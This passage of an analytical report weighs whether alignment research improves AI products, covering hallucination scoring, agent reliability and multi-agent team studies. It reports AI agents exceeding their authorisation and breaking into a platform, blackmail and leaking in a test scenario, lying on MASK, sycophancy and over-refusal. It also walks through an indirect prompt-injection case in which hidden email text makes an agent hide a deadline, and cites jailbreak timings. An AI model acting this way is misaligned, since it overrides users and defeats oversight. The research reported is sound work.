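| Always answers | 80 | 20 | 0 | 800 − 600 = 200 |
| Abstains when unsure | 75 | 5 | 20 | 750 − 150 = 600 |

The cautious model is worth three times as much to the user, though its accuracy is five points lower. If the two models differ only on the 20 questions where the cautious one abstained, the other model got 5 of them right and 15 wrong, a net loss to the user of 400. When an error loses three times what a right answer gains, t = 0.75, but the other model's chance of being right on those questions was only 25%.

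Which model is better depends on the penalty for an error. The two models are worth the same at a penalty of 3.3, and the one that always answers is better at any lower penalty. Someone who wants ideas for a story loses little from a bad one, and many requests to InstructGPT were of that kind.

### What the tests of late 2026 measure

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, uses the t = 0.5 version of this scoring. It tests recall of hard facts in fields such as law, health, business and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. A year earlier, the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The improvement is larger than the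 difference between these scores, because the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

Fable 5.1 came third despite having the highest accuracy, at 68%. The published figures are enough to estimate what each model did with 100 questions.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Abstained or partly answered | 36 | 10 |
| Value if a right answer is worth 10 and a wrong one costs 30 | 440 | 20 |

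The hypothetical pair above is therefore plausible. For a user whom errors harm that much, the model that knows more is worth very little on questions this hard. It becomes the better choice if the harm from an error is less than about half the benefit of a right answer.

The company also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. A model with 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones therefore has a rate of 100%, not 10%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

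OpenAI's figure for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, was 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis put it at 51%. The two tests use different questions and probably count different things, but it is hard to say more. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the 4.2% to 2% on launch day and later changed it back. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the company's technical report gave barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions.

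### Whether the wording gives a guess away

A wrong answer does less damage if it sounds doubtful. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how often models' wrong answers do. They gave five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out what the question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for instance, became a question about the tribe of "this chief". Two raters judged whether each answer was right and whether it contained a hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hadn't been told to state their confidence, so the study measured the doubt that an ordinary user would see.

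When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time and otherwise answered. Their error rate on the questions they answered rose from 39.1% to 52.0%. Only 5.7% of these answers mentioned the missing subject or stated what the model had assumed.

Of the wrong answers, 75.3% carried no hedge, with the share ranging from 60.8% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Wrong answers were hedged more often than right ones (24.7% compared with 11.1%). But a randomly chosen wrong answer had only a 56% chance of sounding less certain than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Ignoring every hedged answer wouldn't have protected a user much, because 40.2% of the unhedged answers were wrong. At the costs in the example above, neither hedged nor unhedged answers were safe to act on.

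The leading commercial models may do better than these results suggest, because Sadi and colleagues turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting and asked for concise answers, which probably discouraged hedging. Their raters also had low agreement about hedges at first, and agreed completely only after rereading the definitions and rescoring the answers.

### How much of the improvement comes from alignment work

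InstructGPT is the clearest case of alignment work reducing hallucination, since preference-based training cut invented content from 41% to 21% without a larger model or a search tool. Later gains are harder to attribute because companies change many things between models, and truthfulness scores tend to rise with general capability.

AA-Omniscience helps distinguish whether a model knows more or guesses less. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points.

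- GPT-5.6 Sol would have given 40 × 0.92 = 36.8 wrong answers per 100 questions.
- With the extra knowledge but the old habit of guessing, there would have been 36 × 0.92 = 33.1.
- With both changes, there were 36 × 0.51 = 18.4.

Greater knowledge then accounts for about a fifth of the reduction, and abstaining more often accounts for the rest. The split barely changes if accuracy started at 50% instead. This is strong evidence that OpenAI changed how the model behaves when it doesn't know an answer, but the figures don't show how OpenAI did it. Two months later, the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Artificial Analysis had revised the questions in between, so the newer model may not be worse.

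Small models can also have low hallucination rates. According to Artificial Analysis, the lowest rate on the test in September 2026 was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Newer models are not always more cautious. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions when it has no access to sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

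Developers can train for calibrated abstention by using the scoring rule as a reward. Another option is to have the model state a probability q that its answer is right, and to subtract (1 − q)² if it is right and q² if it is wrong. When the true chance is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

which is smallest when q equals p. Overstating and understating confidence both cost the model reward, so training pushes it towards an accurate estimate.

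Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, offers a different approach. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's internal activity helps to predict whether its answer is correct. A developer can train a small detector on that activity, using questions with known answers, and have the product warn the user or abstain when the detector flags a likely error. Without such a step, the information doesn't help users. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated without that information reaching the user.

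Some detectors need only the model's outputs. They ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and measure how much the answers vary across groups. Such a detector would flag a model that gave three different birthdays in three attempts, but would miss one that gave the same wrong date every time.

Search tools also reduce hallucination, and credit for that belongs mostly to ordinary product development. But search doesn't help with counting letters, and when it finds nothing useful, a model may still guess because conventional tests rewarded guessing in training. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, from the launch of GPT-5 in 2025, compares models that all had access to search. The older reasoning model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong, and GPT-5's reasoning version got 4.5% wrong. The newer model also made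 slightly fewer correct claims, 7.2 per response against 7.7, but it made about 0.8 fewer false ones, which is a good trade for anyone who acts on the answers. The comparison can't separate the effect of alignment work from that of greater capability, since GPT-5 may also have searched more skilfully.

### Whether buyers see the difference

An abstention is obvious to the user at once, while an error may surface weeks later or never. Return to the two hypothetical models, and suppose users notice only a fraction d of the wrong answers and take the others for right ones. The models then appear to be worth

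always answers: 1,000 − 800d

abstains when unsure: 800 − 200d

If users notice every error, the model that always answers appears to be worth 200 and the cautious one 600, as before. If they notice a quarter of the errors, the figures become 800 and 750, so buyers will prefer the worse product. The cautious model looks better only if users catch more than a third of the errors. Even with unlimited time, the people who checked summaries for critical errors caught fewer than half, and most users check far less.

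Müller and colleagues have begun to measure what users perceive. They had 193 people question AI models in sessions meant to provoke hallucinations, then rate the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants gave 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for non-deceptive presentation, so they were uneasy about the presentation. Nobody has yet compared these ratings with the answers' actual accuracy. Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which people relied too heavily on confident, wrong answers.

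Companies advertise reliability, so they evidently expect some reward for it. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on medical, legal and financial questions, measured on OpenAI's own test set. But buyers can't easily compare such figures between companies, and overall rankings don't always favor the more reliable model. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks above Gemini 4 Carbon in Artificial Analysis' general index, even though it guesses far more often on questions it can't answer correctly.

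Users notice some faults that the rankings miss. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark (极客公园) reports in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers who tried GPT-6.2 complained of instability and more hallucination despite its strong benchmark results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, also describes mostly negative feedback, but attributes it to the model's poor grasp of what users want. These complaints show that buyers look beyond benchmark scores, but not how much they would pay for fewer false answers.

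Professional buyers are better placed than consumers to demand cautious models. Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a test of legal work that checks every document against its sources. Work that meets all the other criteria but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. A law firm that checks its documents this way will see the value of a cautious model and can pay for it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine and never learns that the answer was wrong has no reason to switch to a better chatbot.

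## Robustness research and the reliability of AI agents

A false answer about a medicine does no harm until someone acts on it, but an AI agent acts on its own mistakes. Agents carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account, so one may pay a bill twice or delete the wrong file before anyone has checked its work.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) describe robustness research as work on how systems behave in the worst case, including on unusual inputs, where performance can be poor even when average accuracy is high. For example, an agent that books the right train for 95% of ordinary requests is 95% accurate on those requests. It lacks robustness if it books the wrong train when a customer words the same request differently, and it lacks consistency if it gets an identical request right on Monday and wrong on Tuesday.

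### Training against the worst case

The best-known method for making a model robust comes from image recognition. Researchers found that they could change a picture too slightly for anyone to notice and make a classifier give the wrong label with high confidence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the defence into a precise goal. Let L(θ, x, y) measure how badly a model with parameters θ does on image x, whose correct label is y. Ordinary training makes the average of L small. Adversarial training instead aims to

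minimise over θ: average of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here δ is a change to the image, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as those that alter each pixel by at most a small amount. For each training image, a program starts from a random permitted change and repeatedly nudges the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss, pulling the change back if it leaves S. The developer then trains the model on the altered image, and the program looks for new alterations as the model improves. If the worst-case loss is low for an image, no attack within S will work on it, including attacks nobody has thought of.

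Under the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried, their best networks correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small photographs.

Making a model more robust could also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images when training examples were plentiful, though it could help when they were scarce. They also constructed a simple case in which robustness and accuracy necessarily conflict. Each input contains one strong clue, which points to the right label 95% of the time, and many weak clues, each barely better than chance. A classifier that averages the weak clues is right more than 99% of the time, so ordinary training relies on them. But an attacker who can shift every clue slightly can reverse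 all the weak ones, and that classifier is then right less than 1% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attacker.

No classifier can have both high ordinary accuracy and high accuracy under attack. An attacked input whose strong clue is right looks just like an untouched input of the opposite class whose strong clue is wrong, so the classifier has to give them the same label. The strong clue is right 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time, a ratio of 19 to 1, so each percentage point of ordinary error allows at most 19 points of accuracy under attack. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy therefore can't exceed 19% under attack.

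*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) reports a similar pattern in 18 real image classifiers, where the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. If agents followed this pattern, robustness would be an alignment tax, reducing performance for every user, including those nobody attacks.

### Why a good average isn't enough

If an agent succeeds in 95% of independent attempts and a shop uses it for eight refunds a day, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.95^8, or 66%, so at least one fails about one day in three. The same arithmetic applies to a single job with eight steps that must all succeed. To finish that job 95% of the time, the agent would have to cut its failure rate per step from 5% to about 0.6%.

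Failures aren't always independent. Another agent with the same 95% average might always succeed on most kinds of request and always fail on the rest. If it is given the same randomly chosen request eight times, it has a 95% chance of succeeding every time, compared with 66% if failures were independent. The shop can learn which refunds this agent gets wrong and leave them to a person. When failures are random, the shop can't predict which refunds will go wrong, so someone has to check them all.

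Checking an agent's work can use up most of the time the agent saves. If a task would take a person 20 minutes, checking the agent's work takes 15, and the person has to redo one task in twenty, the agent saves an average of four minutes per task. An agent reliable enough to need no checking would save nearly all 20. Much of an agent's commercial value may therefore depend on the last few percentage points of reliability, and on how bad the remaining failures are.

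### Reliability measured apart from capability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tried to measure agent reliability directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, which involve things like browsing and handling files, and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their work.

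Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes consistency scores for AI agents. An agent's score on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which it succeeded. An agent that succeeds in five runs out of five scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Four successes out of five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The table compares three of the agents.

| | Most reliable agent | Most accurate agent | Least accurate agent |
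|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 74.6% | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Overall reliability | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Consistency of outcome | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Chance of being more confident in a success than in a failure | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The most accurate agent had a consistency of 0.85 over five runs, which means that on roughly a fifth of tasks it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Its confidence was little help in spotting the failures, scoring 0.54 where chance is 0.5. Most agents handled tool failures well. Some had more trouble when the same instructions were reworded, and the worst lost about a quarter of its successes.

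Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability produced only small improvements in reliability. This may slightly understate the improvement. The most accurate agent failed 20% of tasks, compared with 83% for the least accurate, a reduction of about three-quarters. Its shortfall from perfect reliability was 0.15, compared with 0.31, a reduction of about half, so reliability improved, but more slowly than accuracy. On the general assistant tasks, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable.

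One objection is that more capable agents will become reliable anyway, because an agent that never fails is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect and that developers keep giving them harder tasks. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who reviews its work but unacceptable when nobody does. The paper's results come from only two sets of tasks, and the newest models tested are several releases behind the best models of late 2026.

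### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The Princeton study leaves out deliberate attacks. The most important kind for agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and text hidden in a marketing message makes the agent mark a contract deadline as read and leave it out. In nearly every scenario, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's final answer gave the user no sign of it.

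Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers can keep trying, and if attempts were independent, they would have an even chance of at least one success after eight attempts against Gemini and about 138 against Claude. Real attackers would probably do worse than the contestants, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger.

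The value of this improvement to a user depends on how common attacks are. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent saves 30 cents of its user's time per email, that a successful attack costs $2,000, and that one email in 10,000 contains an attack. At a success rate of 8.5%, attacks cost an average of 1.7 cents per email, and at 0.5% they cost 0.1 cents, so either agent is worth using. If one email in 500 contains an attack, the costs rise to 34 cents and 2 cents, and the weaker agent costs more than it saves. Attacks will probably become more common if they are profitable, so today's losses are likely to understate the value of robustness.

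The trade-off seen in image recognition hasn't reappeared in the same form. Among the 13 models, the more capable ones were slightly harder to hijack, though the correlation was weak and could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did about equally well on a test of scientific knowledge, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. *INFUSE* (2026), a later test of 19 models, also supports the view that capability alone doesn't make an agent robust, so robustness research may still have something to add.

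Defences can still make a product less useful. *INFUSE* found that giving the agent stricter instructions was the most effective single defence, but that the effect on usefulness varied between models. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cybersecurity coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses legitimate requests more often.

Newer models seem to be harder to hijack. Anthropic says Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection test from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the competition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. Hidden instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time, compared with about 0.05% for attacks typed directly by a user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives a lower rate for hidden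 instructions, about 2.9%, for GPT-6 Sol in October. These are companies' own tests, which may have changed between models, and they don't measure how often anyone breaks into a real product.

### When agents work in teams

Companies increasingly split large jobs among several agents. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents met business goals better than single agents but were less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why, using five Claude models on two software tasks and ten consulting tasks.

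One of the software tasks was to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging everyone else at $500 each already costs an average of $1,445. Either a single agent did the whole job or a manager divided it among eight coders.

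With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and at most 5 for the two weaker models. However, more capable models didn't consistently have larger gaps. On the other software task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

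Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the software tasks. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it did harm, and to fix the harm when they noticed it. Each coder tended to stick to its own part. Across all five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. The difference shrank to 4 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in the news task.

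Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, and neither did a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file, worked better. In the sepsis task, the share of cases caught rose 26 points with a safety lead and 32 points when the manager also wrote a safety document. The lead and document together were the most reliable remedy in both software tasks. An equivalent ethics lead also helped on the consulting tasks with Opus 4.1, the model with the clearest gap there.

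Failing to test the finished program is a defect for any customer, but some customers might have chosen the lower safety score for the lower costs that came with it. The study doesn't show how often teams go wrong when their goals are compatible, as they are in much ordinary work.

### Which gains come from safety research

Recovering from a failed connection is ordinary software engineering, and most agents in the Princeton study were already close to the maximum score for it, so safety research probably deserves little credit for that ability. Agents' stated confidence also matches their success rates better than it used to. Rabanser and colleagues suspect this is the result of deliberate training, although developers don't publish enough to confirm it. If it is, part of the credit belongs to the same work on honesty that reduces hallucination.

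Resistance to hidden instructions has a clearer research history. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it rewarded for finding successful attacks. This is a version of the worst-case search in Mądry and colleagues' formula, and training a model on the attacks it finds would be adversarial training with text instead of pixels. But the set of permitted changes is far larger, because an attacker can put any text on a web page. No program can search every possibility, so the developer trains only on attacks that someone has found. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more examples of attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. The early work was motivated by practical security problems. Mądry and colleagues mention self-driving cars,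 face recognition and malware detection, which have little to do with human extinction.

Much of the protection lies outside the model. In Anthropic's 2026 figures for agents that use a browser, compared by VentureBeat, attacks without added safeguards succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the newer Opus 4.8, a drop of about two-fifths. Adding safeguards cut the Opus 4.8 rate by a further 98%, to 0.5%. Such safeguards typically filter what the model reads or limit what it can do, which is standard practice in computer security. A better model can also make a large difference, since the rate for Mythos Preview was 5.9% without safeguards. However, the figures don't show how much of the difference between models came from robustness training rather than other changes.

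The most direct claim that alignment makes agents more useful comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which says that users can delegate tasks with greater confidence in the model's judgment. The company gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Users who ask an agent to fix one file benefit if it doesn't alter ten others. However, OpenAI designed the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the result may mainly show that the company fixed a failure it already knew about. Most of the benefit to users would come from delegating more tasks as agents become more trustworthy, but nobody has measured how many more they delegate.

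The safety lead is easier to trace, because it came out of an alignment project and any customer can try it by changing a few instructions. It also comes from a neglected area. Delaney and colleagues reviewed 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed none as research on the safety of several AI systems working together. They classed ten as robustness research, which companies also have commercial reasons to do.

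## Separating alignment gains from general progress in AI

Honesty and robustness can also improve without anyone working on them, because larger models trained on better data make fewer mistakes of most kinds. A product gain is therefore due to alignment research only if larger and better-trained models wouldn't have produced it on their own. Suppose a company's old model answers 60% of a set of questions truthfully and its new one answers 80%. If the new model would have managed 75% without its alignment training, alignment research accounts for 5 of the 20 points gained.

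But nobody knows the 75% figure. To find it, the company would have to train a second version of the new model that it doesn't intend to sell, because it usually changes the model's size, the pretraining text, the demonstrations and the rewards all at once between releases. Even a model that has only been pretrained may have picked up some alignment indirectly. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) acknowledges that the web pages DeepSeek used for pretraining contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, which had been trained with RLHF.

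### Ranking models by capability and by safety

A cheaper approach is to check whether, across many finished models, the more capable ones also score better on safety tests. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) did this with 26 chat models and 27 base models, which have had only pretraining. The title refers to presenting ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

They first gave each model a capability score based on 12 benchmarks, covering things like school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread, then used as the score the weighted sum of the 12 results on which the models differed most (the first principal component). This score captured 70.8% of the variation among chat models, so a single number summarises most of what the benchmarks measure. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, and a Qwen model with half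 a billion parameters scored −7.56.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. If there are four models and two neighbours swap places, the result is 80%. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low.

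The table gives some of their results for chat models. They oriented every score so that a higher score means a safer model. The two calibration rows show the correlation with accuracy on a knowledge test rather than with the capability score.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Calibration, mixed with accuracy | 95.5% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
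| ANLI | Handling sentences chosen because they fooled older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, judged by AI | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Quality of conversation, judged by users | 62.1% |
| Calibration error | Calibration alone | 20.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
| Automated jailbreaks (two methods) | The same, against a program that searches for attacks | −28.4% and −42.8% |
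| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Correlations with training compute alone were similar, including 83.1% for TruthfulQA and 79.8% for MT-Bench.

On robustness tests, models do better on fixed collections of difficult examples as they improve generally, but not against attacks designed to break them. Among 63 image classifiers, ordinary accuracy had a 97.9% correlation with performance on a set of naturally confusing photographs and a −41.8% correlation with performance against the kind of pixel-by-pixel attack that Mądry and colleagues used.

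Results on calibration can depend heavily on the choice of measure. The Brier score works like the squared-error penalty for misstated confidence described earlier, which averages (q − p)² + p(1 − p). A model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence has an expected error of 0.24, while one that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence has an expected error of 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better Brier score because it is right more often. Keeping only the first term removes most of the correlation with general capability. By that measure, chat models were worse calibrated than base models, with an error 11.5% higher on average, so the training that made models pleasant to use may also have made their confidence less trustworthy.

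### What has changed since 2024

The models in the study are now several generations old, but some of its classifications have held up well. Ren and colleagues found that GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions popular in research on supervising advanced AI, had a 77.7% correlation with capability. Safety researchers now routinely use it to measure capability.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, also found a difference between knowing the truth and telling it. The researchers first put models in situations that gave them a reason to state something false, such as writing a misleading press statement. They then asked neutral questions to establish what the models believed, and counted a statement that contradicted those beliefs as a lie. Across 27 models, accuracy had a correlation of 87.3% with training computation,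 while honesty had a correlation of −59.9%. Anyone who measured honesty by correct answers alone would have concluded that models trained with more computation were more honest.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute's testers needed 10 minutes to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The institute attributes such differences mostly to how much effort companies put into their defences. In this case, the improvement came from safety work rather than scale, although the defences include monitoring outside the model.

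*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) also found no stable relationship between capability and safety. In a fictional scenario that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, more capable models behaved worse, but the correlation weakened from −0.44 across 21 models to −0.16 across 40. For jailbreaks, the correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.34 as the sample grew. Models of similar capability from different developers often had quite different safety scores, which suggests that developers' choices matter. The study also shows how small samples can mislead, since a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models vanished across 18.

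The sycophancy result looks the least secure. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) gave models hard mathematics problems with misleading hints. GPT-5.1 followed the hint in 8 of 100 cases. The much older GPT-3.5 never did, apparently because it couldn't construct an argument for the wrong answer. On easier problems, GPT-3.5 gave in 24–32% of the time. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found no sign that more capable models resist pressure better, but *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found that, among small models that interpret images, sycophancy fell sharply as model size increased.

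Preference training may explain part of the original pattern. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), sycophancy grew with the number of preference pairs used in training. If larger models received more of this training, that alone would make them look more sycophantic. But Ren and colleagues found nearly the same correlation (−65.6%) among base models, which had received no preference training.

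### What a correlation leaves open

An 81.2% correlation does not show that TruthfulQA scores rose because models became more capable, or that alignment work contributed little. The table shows three hypothetical histories of the same four models. In each cell, the first number is what the model would score without alignment training, and the second is what the training adds.

| | Least capable | Second | Third | Most capable |
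|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment does nothing | 40 + 0 | 50 + 0 | 60 + 0 | 70 + 0 |
| Alignment helps every model equally | 20 + 20 | 30 + 20 | 40 + 20 | 50 + 20 |
| Alignment explains every difference | 40 + 0 | 40 + 10 | 40 + 20 | 40 + 30 |

The final scores are 40, 50, 60 and 70 in every row, so the correlation with capability is always 100%. In the second row, the method helps all models by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged, so even a large benefit doesn't affect the correlation. The third row is a real possibility, because the companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most alignment training.

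The base models have had no alignment training, yet their capability still correlated 69.7% with TruthfulQA and 64.2% with MT-Bench, and some of the best base models beat many chat models on MT-Bench. So capability improves these scores even without alignment training, and the third row can't fully explain the correlation. But these results can't distinguish the first row from the second.

Separating alignment gains from general progress requires holding the model fixed and changing only the training. InstructGPT is better evidence than any correlation because it started from GPT-3, and human raters preferred its outputs to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. In 2022, that much extra scale did not make up for the lack of alignment training.

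More recently, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three versions of steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it writes. They raised the honesty of Llama-3.3-70B on the MASK test from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2% without making the model larger.

Ren and colleagues note that even the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model. But they worry that norms of holding the model fixed don't last, because once a score is popular, developers can improve it by building a more capable model. That is a good reason to distrust a company's advertised safety scores, but it doesn't weaken the evidence from an experiment that held the model fixed.

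### The experiment nobody has run

An ablation removes one component of a system and measures what is lost. To settle how much alignment research adds to a current product, an ablation would need to:

- start from one current base model, trained on text with as few answers from aligned models as possible;
- give one copy the alignment training, and spend the same computation and labeling budget on ordinary product training for another;
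- have people use both copies for real work without knowing which is which, and record errors and time saved as well as preferences;
- repeat this at several model sizes, to see whether the advantage shrinks as models grow.

No published experiment appears to meet all four conditions, and even much simpler comparisons are uncommon. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that developers rarely isolate what reinforcement learning adds beyond the earlier training on demonstrations.

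*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is probably the closest recent attempt to separate alignment gains from general progress. Researchers at Amazon trained an open base model with 106 billion parameters in eight stages, ending with RLHF, and tested it before and after each stage. An AI judge compared its answers with those of an early GPT-4. Even after the seven earlier stages, RLHF raised the model's win rate from 83.1% to 89.1% on difficult requests and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, while the monitored scores for mathematics and instruction following changed by at most 1.3 points.

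This could be an overestimate, because they didn't try spending the same computation on something else. Some of the gain may also come from correcting a problem from earlier stages, in which answers had grown longer without becoming correspondingly more useful. The base model's original developer had reached 60.3% on creative writing with its own training. On the other hand, the demonstrations included answers from models that had already been through post-training, such as DeepSeek's R1, so the "before" model already reflected some alignment work.

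DeepSeek's own results for R1 show a similar pattern. The last stage of training raised its score on one test of user preference from 62.1 to 87.6, and its score on competition mathematics only from 78.1 to 79.8. But that stage combined general requests with reasoning tasks, so the gain can't be attributed to preference learning alone.

The result was less clear when people judged the responses. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), curated demonstrations produced a large improvement, and adding preference pairs produced a further improvement too small to distinguish from chance.

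Studying each training stage separately can also miss part of its effect. *Olmo 3* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and other rewards brought larger gains after preference tuning than directly after demonstrations. Some of the benefit of preference tuning therefore appears only after reinforcement learning, which would normally get the credit. Olmo 3's developers released the model at each stage, and *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared 13 of these versions, including some that skipped both demonstrations and preference tuning. Outside researchers could use them to run a small version of the decisive experiment, though these models have 7 billion parameters and are far from the best of 2026.

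### Safety research by definition

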